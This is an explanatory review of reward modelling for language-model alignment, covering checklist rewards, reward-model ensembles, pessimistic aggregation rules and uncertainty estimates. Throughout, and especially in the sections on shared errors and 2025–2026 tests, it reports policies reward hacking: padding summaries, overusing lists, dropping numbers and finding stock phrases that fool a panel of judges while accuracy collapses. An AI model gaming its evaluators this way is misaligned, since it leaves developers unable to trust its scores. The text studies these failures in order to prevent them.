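Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most rewards ignore it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, reward it on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the steps. Their method takes the criteria from preference pairs:

1. GPT-4o reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and lists the considerations that made the preferred one better.
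2. During training, a judge marks the policy's reasoning on each item with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.
3. The average mark *s* becomes a checklist reward of (s − 6)/4, or zero if *s* is below 6.
4. A conventional reward model scores the final answer between 0 and 1.

Good reasoning and good answers tend to go together, with a correlation of about 0.5 in the team's tests. Adding the two rewards would partly count the same thing twice. The method therefore keeps a running average α of the ratio between them, and adds only the part of the checklist reward that the answer's score doesn't predict:

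bonus = max(checklist reward − α × answer score, 0).

Suppose α is 0.8 and the reasoning averages 9, which gives a checklist reward of 0.75. The bonus is 0.35 if the answer scores 0.5, and 0.03 if the answer scores 0.9. The same reasoning gets a larger bonus when the answer is worse, so if the developer gave the bonus too much weight, the worse answer could get the higher total.

The team trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with those of models trained without the checklist. The models trained with the checklist won more often than they lost, by 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points. The full method also beat a version without the subtraction, by 1.7 to 8.8 points. The test sets are small, so the result for any one model could be partly due to chance, but all five improved. The judge can assess only what the policy writes, so a policy could learn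 to mention every consideration without using it.

### What developers use in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading open model, describes training separate specialists by GRPO. For tasks that are easy to check, the rewards came from rules and test cases. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. According to the report, this takes only a small amount of human annotation. DeepSeek then trained the final model to imitate more than ten specialists, so the rewards shaped it only indirectly.

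When the same network serves as both policy and judge, an error learned in training may lead it to give a wrong answer and then approve that answer. Taking more votes from the same network won't remove an error that the votes share.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report that the Chinese developers of the open models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also used rubric-like criteria, but often documented them only in part. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* describes rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

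The evidence on closed models is older. OpenAI published its rule-based rewards in 2024, and Shan and Shao trace the use of written principles back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model criticises and compares answers using a list of principles. Those papers show that both companies were already using more than human comparisons, but not which rewards they use to train their current models.

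Learned preference models are still used where people can recognise a better answer but can't easily say in advance what would make it better, as in creative writing or general helpfulness. They often supply one part of the reward, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, ByteDance's hybrid system and the checklist method.

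## Combining several reward models

Every learned reward model overrates some bad answers. One remedy is to use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models into one. When one model overrates an answer, the others can lower the combined score. This fails when all the models make the same mistake.

### The aggregation rules

The simplest rules take the mean or the median of the members' scores. Two others are deliberately pessimistic. The minimum takes the lowest score that any member gives. The variance penalty takes

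mean − λ × variance,

where the variance measures how widely the members' scores spread and λ sets the price of disagreement. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead.

Suppose three reward models score three answers to one prompt. Answer A is good. Answer B is bad, but the first model overrates it. Answer C is also bad, and all three models overrate it. With λ = 0.5, the rules give these combined scores:

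| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The median, the minimum and the variance penalty all pick A. If C is also available, every rule picks it. Pessimism can also lead to the worse choice. If the first model's high score for B were accurate and the other two scores were too low, only the mean would pick the better answer between A and B.

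These rules assume that the members' scores are comparable, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, and this constant may differ between members. Suppose the second and third models add 10 to every score for this prompt. The mean still ranks A and B as before, since both gain the same amount. But the first model now gives the lowest score for both responses, so the minimum depends only on that model and favours B. The variance penalty now favours B too, with a score of 5.1 against −2.5 for A. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with their penalty on the sum of the two scores in each training pair. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that standardising each model's scores over a whole dataset isn't enough, because the constants can still differ from prompt to prompt.

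### How pessimistic to be

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*:

combined score = −β log(average of e^(−score/β)).

The formula describes an imaginary opponent who reweights the members to make the average score as low as possible, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence from equal weights. If β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change the weights, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. In between, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals

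mean − variance/(2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Real scores may be far from normally distributed. In the example, λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and the exact formula then gives B a score of 1.18, while the variance penalty gives it 0.23. No reweighting of the three models could produce 0.23, because the lowest score from any member is 0.6. The variance penalty is too large here because it penalizes a surprisingly high score as much as a surprisingly low one.

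Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is even harder to estimate from a few scores than its variance. With five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. They also suggest using the policy's KL weight as β, which would remove the need to tune λ. At a KL weight of 0.01, this would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the value in the example, and would magnify every error in the estimated variance. They allow for a separate constant to adjust the pessimism, but choosing that constant in practice amounts to tuning λ.

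### What averaging removes

Averaging helps only to the extent that the members' errors differ. Afrin and Shihab write each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose there are *k* members, every error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Then, once the free constants agree,

variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

expected variance among the members = σ² × (k − 1)(1 − ρ)/k.

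The error variance of a single reward model, σ², splits into the part that remains after averaging the ensemble and the part that appears as disagreement among its members. With five members and independent errors, 20% remains and 80% appears as disagreement. With a correlation of 0.8 between errors, 84% remains and only 16% appears as disagreement. As the errors become more correlated, the ensemble therefore gets less reliable while its members agree more.

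Correlation between members' errors also limits how much extra members can help. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the test measured quality with another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error that all four members share.

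The paper also bounds how much the winning response's score overstates its quality in best-of-n sampling. If the errors average zero for each prompt and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement is at most √(2v log n), where *v* is the variance of the combined score's error. For σ = 1 and n = 64, the bound is 2.9 for a single model, 1.3 for five models with independent errors, and 2.3 for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56.

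*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a more optimistic result for policies that exactly solve the KL-penalised objective. As the number of reward models *n* grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on the gold reward itself. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound on the gap. But the theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws whose average, over all possible training runs, is exactly the gold reward. A shared bias towards long answers would violate that assumption, and the paper leaves this case to future work.

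### Five small reward models against a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles in RLHF for language models. They used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and in the main experiments they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five reward models, with 44 million parameters each, from the same pretrained network and on the same labels. The models differed only in the initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the training data.

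In best-of-n sampling with *n* up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With clean labels, none of the rules the team tested (the mean and two pessimistic rules, the minimum and a variance penalty) led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, only the mean led to overoptimization.

The win rates are easier to interpret than the percentages, because reward scores have no natural zero. With noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen answer got a higher gold score than a single model's on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the team used. When the ensemble's members had 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

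With PPO and no KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy improved much less as a result. An ensemble therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point before overoptimization begins.

The researchers also measured how much the ensemble members disagreed about the policy's answers. When they trained the policy on the mean reward from the noisy-label models, the variance among members grew to about two and a half times its starting value. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. Training on the mean had moved the policy towards answers that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

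An ensemble doesn't need many members. Going from three to four brought a visible gain, but a fifth usually added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. The pessimistic rules also remained effective when the team reversed 35% of the labels and when it extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

### Different pretraining against different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues examined whether the source of the differences between ensemble members matters. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, giving each copy different random initial weights and a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different random seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a conversation, both of which used labels from people.

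All 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, but they often gave their highest scores to different answers. Two 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining agreed on the best of 16 summaries only 40% of the time. Two models with the same pretraining agreed 57% of the time, because fine-tuning adapts features that the network learned during pretraining.

That similarity carries over to the models' mistakes. One 3-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 2.88 to the summaries it ranked best of 64. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared about half of the first model's 0.53-point excess over models with different pretraining.

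The team compared ensembles of five by how often their best-of-n choice beat an answer from the starting policy, according to an 11-billion-parameter reward model. The 3-billion-parameter models achieved these win rates:

| Rule | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, different fine-tuning only | Helpfulness, different pretraining | Helpfulness, different fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
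| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |

Single reward models averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on helpfulness. Both kinds of ensemble did better, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining always beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less, though the mean did best in every column of the results.

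PPO brought out a larger difference. The table below shows the evaluator's average reward for helpfulness policies trained with the smallest reward models, which have 220 million parameters:

| KL weight | Single model | Mean, different fine-tuning only | Mean, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the single reward model, the ensemble with different fine-tuning and the ensemble with different pretraining perform nearly equally. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first, followed by the ensemble with different fine-tuning. The ensemble with different pretraining fails last, but it too does worse at a penalty of 0.025 than at 0.05. The larger reward models are more robust, and their ensembles with different pretraining show no such decline in the range tested.

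The same experiments allow a rough comparison between an ensemble and one larger model. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.9 billion parameters in total. An ensemble of five models with different pretraining won 85.0% of comparisons on summaries and 79.2% on helpfulness, while an ensemble of five that differed only in fine-tuning won 81.4% and 77.6%. A single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% and 77.9%, so it is about as good as the better kind of ensemble and takes similar compute to run. Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles are attractive because a developer can fine-tune copies of an existing model without paying to pretrain a larger one. That argument applies only to ensembles that differ in fine-tuning alone, since the better kind requires several pretrained models.

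### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the answers of policies trained with PPO on ensembles of 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining. They found habits that the ensemble had failed to prevent:

- On helpfulness prompts, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post doubled too.
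- On a third task, which rewarded summaries of news articles for being factually consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Policies trained on individual ensemble members developed the same habits, although only three of the five learned to write so many lists. In the news task, a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, so every reward model gave such summaries higher scores. Ensembles brought only small gains on that task, and using members with different pretraining hardly helped.

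The lists are the most puzzling case, because about 8% of the preferred answers and 8% of the rejected ones in the preference data were lists, so the labels contained no obvious reason to reward them. The researchers didn't ask people whether the lists made the answers worse, and some probably suited the question. The copied passages and missing numbers are clearer failures.

### Why disagreement says little far from the data

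Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble works best as a warning of errors when the answers resemble those in the models' training data. As policy training moves answers away from that data, all the models can err in the same direction, so they may not disagree even when they are wrong.

Suppose three reward models have each learned to reward length, and they score an answer of length L at 0.9L, 1.0L and 1.1L. The training data contain only answers of length 2 or less, for which true quality equals L. For longer answers, true quality stays at 2. At length 10, the mean score is 10, which is 8 too high, but the standard deviation among the three scores is only 0.8.

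Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help in this example, because the penalised score is still 0.92L, which rises with length. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 does make the score fall, because the variance grows with the square of the length, but only beyond a length of 150.

Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can determine the shared error from the scores alone, so a better rule for combining the scores can't solve this problem. If every member overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and the members were right. Scores of 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 could belong to a bad answer like C or to an excellent one.

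### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles, with a small KL penalty for PPO, practically eliminate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Differences in ensemble diversity can't explain the disagreement, because Coste and colleagues got the more optimistic result with the less diverse ensembles, whose members all shared the same pretraining.

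The labels and the evaluator are more likely explanations. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the gold model both produced the labels and graded the results. If it overrated long answers, the small models would learn to do the same, and longer answers would score higher in the evaluation. They also added noise by flipping labels at random, which an ensemble handles better than the consistent biases that human labels can contain.

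Results from a second evaluator give some support to this explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues graded the ensembles with an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare answers. PaLM 2 still preferred ensembles to single models, but its judgements showed more reward hacking in policies trained with PPO.

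The experiments also disagree about the mean. It overoptimized with noisy labels in one experiment, but was usually the best rule in the one by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found a slight advantage for pessimistic rules only with smaller reward models on the summarisation task. Small models and noisy labels make it more likely that one member badly overrates an answer, which a pessimistic rule guards against. A longer search is also more likely to find such an answer, and Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 64, while the other team went up to n = 12,500.

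### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly confirms that ensembles help with noisy labels. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) repeated the comparison on answers from Gemma and Llama 3 models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To save compute, it used reward models that were small networks or sets of decision trees, each reading a fixed list of numbers that summarised an answer. The researchers could train 12,000 of these models in a day without a graphics processor. Averaging ten models improved the results significantly, but the gain shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.

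Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each problem from a 360-million-parameter model. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score across the five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, compared with 7.5% for the single judge that had done best on separate data. Using the minimum score instead gave 10.8%, and no rule was clearly better than the mean. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates, so every rule failed on most of the problems it could have got right. The ensemble reduced how much the winning scores were overstated much more than it improved the choice of answers.

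Newer evidence also suggests that pessimism can go too far. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a policy against the worst reward function within a set distance of the learned one. Its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. Their own method, which scores a policy by how far it falls short of the best policy under the same reward function, reached 1.43. The worst-case method perturbs a single reward model rather than taking the minimum of several, so the result is only indirect evidence against the minimum rule.

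The most discouraging result is that a policy can learn to exploit even a group of judges built by different companies. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on school mathematics without showing it or its judges the right answers. Four language models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral families, each gave the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the log probabilities. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, much as with a single judge. The policy had found stock phrases and patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

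Averaging logarithms is already a fairly pessimistic rule. If three judges give a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. The policy therefore had to score well with most of the judges, and it succeeded. One of the four was the policy itself, which may have made this easier, but the other three were fixed models from other developers. Models from different families probably differ more than copies of T5 with different random seeds, but even this diversity doesn't guarantee protection.

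All these recent tests used policies and answer-writing models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They don't show how much an ensemble of today's strongest reward models would help, or whether stronger models share fewer errors.

### Members that judge different things

Developers can also make ensemble members differ by training each one to judge something different. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) split each type of task into separate abilities, such as empathy and richness of content for role play. A separate expert learned to judge each ability from labels provided by a commercial language model. A small network then learned from human preferences how to combine the experts. Its inputs were the experts' internal features rather than their final scores, so it could pick up relationships between abilities that a simple average would miss.

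With 1.8-billion-parameter models, this system agreed with human preferences 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the methods it was compared with, including the mean, minimum and variance-penalty ensembles. On role play, the model was 56% accurate before it was split into experts, and the full system was 68% accurate. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of combining experts, because the experts also learned from extra labels that the ordinary ensembles didn't have. The combining network can correct errors that the experts share only if its human training labels expose them.

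### Using disagreement and outside checks to find errors

Developers can also use disagreement between reward models to find mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The low score is required because disagreement alone might turn up answers that both models rate highly, but to different degrees. This search can find an answer like B, which one model overrates, but not one like C, because no member of the ensemble gives C a low score.

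An outside check can expose errors of that kind. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable through a long training run that had otherwise ended in collapse. Providing answers for only 1% worked nearly as well, with a slight loss of accuracy. The policy couldn't distinguish the prompts with known answers from the rest, so a trick that fooled the judge on the other 99% still risked a low reward. This method requires questions with verifiable answers. For open-ended writing, the nearest equivalent is a small set of careful human judgements on the policy's latest answers.

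## Cheaper ensembles and other estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the memory and compute of one, and during reinforcement learning all five must score every response the policy writes. At 16-bit precision, the weights alone of five 70-billion-parameter models fill 700 gigabytes. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that one 1.1-billion-parameter model scored a batch of 32 responses in 0.38 seconds, while an ensemble of four took 1.54 seconds. Training the ensemble took about four hours, compared with one hour for the single model.

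Most ways of reducing the computation an ensemble needs make its members share part of their network. This sharing also makes the members more alike, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with more similar members give less protection.

### Several heads on one network

The ensemble that needs the least compute is one network with several scalar heads. The network processes each response once, and each extra head adds only a few thousand multiplications. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores. PPO against a single reward model led to overoptimization, as measured by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. PPO against the three-headed model reached about the same gold reward as PPO against an ensemble of three separate models.

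Each head multiplies the same hidden state *h* by its own weights, so two heads' scores differ only by (w₁ − w₂)·h. If the network gives a real citation and an invented one the same hidden state, each head gives them the same score, and the heads' disagreement can't reveal the problem. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among heads on a shared network was only weakly related to the model's errors. Ahmed and colleagues, who cite this work, suspect that the result was specific to summarisation. Their own comparison doesn't settle the matter, because they trained each separate model for three passes over the data and the shared one for a single pass.

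### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ throughout the network. It freezes each large weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer can store many sets of these corrections, called adapters, beside one copy of the original model. This mostly saves memory, because each adapter changes the hidden states from the early layers onwards and so needs its own pass over the response.

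Adapters trained in the usual way also turn out too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that their disagreement was a poor measure of uncertainty, probably because each adapter learns only a small change to the same frozen model. They therefore stack the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and reward a high value of

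nuclear norm / Frobenius norm.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches space in different directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If two members have single-row A matrices and both rows are (1, 0), the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1.41. The extra term pushes the adapters to use different parts of the hidden state.

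Ensemble members that use different features can still make the same mistakes. Zhai and colleagues also apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the members' average score, so the loss stays the same if one member's score gap on a pair widens by a point and another's narrows by a point. The loss therefore doesn't make the members agree on familiar responses, although disagreement is a useful warning only if it is low on those responses.

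### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout and the starting checkpoint. They then average the models' weights into a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from a shared starting point, and a model on the straight line between the two is at least as accurate as interpolating between their accuracies would predict. This fails for networks trained from scratch, so weight averaging can't use separate pretraining, the most effective kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

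When the models' weights differ only slightly, averaging the weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging the scores. The two methods give different scores where the models have memorised wrong labels. A toy network shows why. In this network, each feature affects the score through the product of two weights, one that detects the feature and one that adds it to the score. Two training runs both learn a real sign of quality, with both weights at 1. Both also memorise the same wrong label, one through feature P and the other through feature Q. Each run sets both weights to 1 for the feature it uses and to 0 for the other.

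The mislabelled response has both features, so memorisation adds 1 point to each model's score, and averaging the scores leaves the full point. Averaging the weights instead gives P and Q a weight of 0.5 each. Each then contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The real sign of quality still contributes 1, because both runs stored it in the same place. If M runs all memorise the label differently, averaging their weights leaves only 1/M of the memorised error.

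Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. A policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, and averaging up to ten models delayed the collapse in gold reward. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training pairs, so the test couldn't expose any bias in those labels.

The toy network also shows the method's weakness, because averaging fully preserves any shortcut that every run learns in the same way, just as it preserves a real sign of quality. This is consistent with Hahm and colleagues' experiment, in which WARM failed to limit the planted bias. Averaging also leaves only one score, so the developer can no longer measure disagreement.

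### Merging experts

Fu and Xue use one training run to create the differences between ensemble members. They copy each feed-forward layer of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts". A shared expert processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router divides the remaining 0.25 among two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preference pairs, they average each set of eight experts back into one layer. The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary reward model, while the unmerged version takes 2.4 times as long. Training takes twice as long as it does for a single model.

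The experts start identical and differ only because the router sends them different tokens. In the merged layer, the shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75 and the other seven have an average weight below 0.04. Fu and Xue tune those seven weights on 1,000 preference pairs, but this probably does very little because it lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. With Adam, which they use elsewhere, that would change the ratio between any two of the weights by only about 4%.

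With a 13-billion-parameter gold model, gold reward during PPO rose higher with this method than with a single reward model and stayed well above it, though it still fell after its peak. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy trained with the six-expert version on 36.4% of prompts and the policy trained with a single reward model on 21.3%. When the six-expert policy was compared with one trained on the mean of four reward models, it was preferred on 22.0% of prompts and the four-model policy on 17.6%. The four-expert policy did worse than the four-model policy, preferred on 11.8% of prompts against 17.1%.

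These are small margins over weak baselines. The single 1.1-billion-parameter model ranked only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the merged model reached 57.6%. Averaging four models gave 55.0%, which is surprising if each one was really below chance. Merging may also have a drawback, since gold reward generally kept rising with the unmerged six-expert model but peaked and then declined with the merged one.

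### Bayesian estimates from one model

A developer can also estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Monte Carlo dropout does this by running the model several times with different units randomly switched off. Bayesian methods estimate how far the weights could change while the model still fits the labels almost as well. The Laplace approximation, a common shortcut, starts from the trained weights and measures how sharply the loss rises around them. The more sharply it rises as a weight changes, the more tightly the labels constrain that weight. The approximation describes the plausible weights with a normal distribution, whose spread implies a spread of scores for each response.

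Covering every weight in a large network would take far too much computation, so developers restrict the calculation to a small part of the network. The seminar slides *bayesian reward models for llm alignment* (2025) describe a version that covers the LoRA weights and subtracts a multiple of the score's standard deviation or variance from the score. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* uses only the last layer's hidden states and trains the policy against pessimistic versions of the reward.

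For a scalar head, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let *d* be the difference between the chosen and rejected hidden states in a training pair. Add up the matrices ddᵀ over all pairs, plus a constant λ on the diagonal, and call the result S. In a simplified form that treats every pair alike, the uncertainty of a response with hidden state *h* is

u = √(hᵀ S⁻¹ h).

Suppose the first entry of *h* records length and the second records citations. In 100 training pairs, the answers differ by 1 in length and never in citations. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of S are 101 and 1. A response with *h* = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with *h* = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. The second value is correctly higher, because the training pairs provide no information about the effect of citations.

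The calculation does much worse when a familiar feature has an extreme value. A response with *h* = (10, 0) has an uncertainty of 1.0, but it scores 10 if the head gives length a weight of 1. The calculation accounts for uncertainty about how much each unit of length is worth, but it assumes that the tenth unit is worth as much as the first.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by checking it against held-out data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to reward models that learn from ratings:

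1. The reward model predicts a series of quantiles for each response's rating, such as the value the rating has a 10% chance of falling below. The median serves as the reward.
2. Neighbouring quantiles divide the scale into bins. For each held-out response, the developer counts how many neighbouring bins it takes, starting with the narrowest block, to cover the true rating.
3. The developer picks a number of bins that covers 90% of the held-out ratings, and uses the narrowest block of that many bins as the interval for each new response.

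The guarantee needs almost no assumptions about the reward model. With 99 held-out responses, the developer takes the 90th smallest count. If a new response comes from the same source as these, its count is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the one the developer took. But training changes the policy, so its responses stop coming from that source and the guarantee no longer applies, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

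They use the interval's width to estimate the noise in each score, and multiply the response's GRPO advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

The signal variance is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. If the signal variance is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

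In their own example, a user wants a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the mean score of the four answers is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of 1.66 and the concise one −0.15. The weighting shrinks the padded answer's advantage, but the formula still subtracts the unweighted mean of 9. The concise answer's advantage therefore stays negative, and training still makes the policy less likely to produce it.

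The formula also appears to overstate the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but if the noise is normal, that width is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations, so the estimated standard deviation is twice as large as it should be.

Pan and colleagues measured R² on the half of the test responses that each method was most certain about. Their method scored 0.543 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.527 for the best alternatives, 0.395 for an ensemble and 0.357 for a model that picked its half at random. It also came first on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. This score depends on how accurate a method's predictions are as well as how well it estimates uncertainty. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments test only predictions, and the limitations section leaves policy training to future work.

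### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Disagreement gives no warning when every member makes the same mistake on an unfamiliar response. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The network does this well on responses like those it trained on and badly on others, so its squared error measures novelty. Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest value of

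reward − λ × error.

The name reverses an older idea from reinforcement learning, in which a "curious" agent earns a bonus for finding situations it can't predict.

The team tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. They trained the novelty network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tried it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Accuracy at n = 512 was:

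| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward and novelty penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Novelty penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% at a smaller *n* and then fell. The penalty prevented most of that decline and slightly raised the peak. But the reward model contributed little, since choosing the most typical response without it (last row) worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Some of the benefit may come from penalising responses in the wrong format. In one of the paper's examples, the response with the highest reward among 1,000 was wrong and left out the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

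The choice of features mattered. When the small network learned to reproduce a random network's output instead, the best final accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9%. A novelty network that fits too well is also less useful, because its error is then low on unfamiliar responses too. The larger networks had about half the error of the smaller ones on ordinary responses, but gave final accuracies of 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones.

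A novelty penalty lowers the scores of good new ideas as well as new ways of exploiting the reward model. This does little harm on school mathematics, where the policy's usual answer is often right, but it could do much more in a training run meant to teach the policy something new. Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only with best-of-n sampling.

### Comparing the estimates

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four methods on the same data: 20 small heads on a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, dropout in a model trained with DPO, and the Bayesian scalar head. Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty *u*. The researchers use *u* to form an interval around the score, and they call a judgement confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap.

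Their ranking score rewards confident right judgements and penalises confident wrong ones. If T and F are the numbers of right and wrong judgements, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them, the score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT), with α = 0.2.

Suppose a model judges 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident in 400 of its correct judgments and 20 of its wrong ones. Its score is 400/840 − 20/360 = 0.42.

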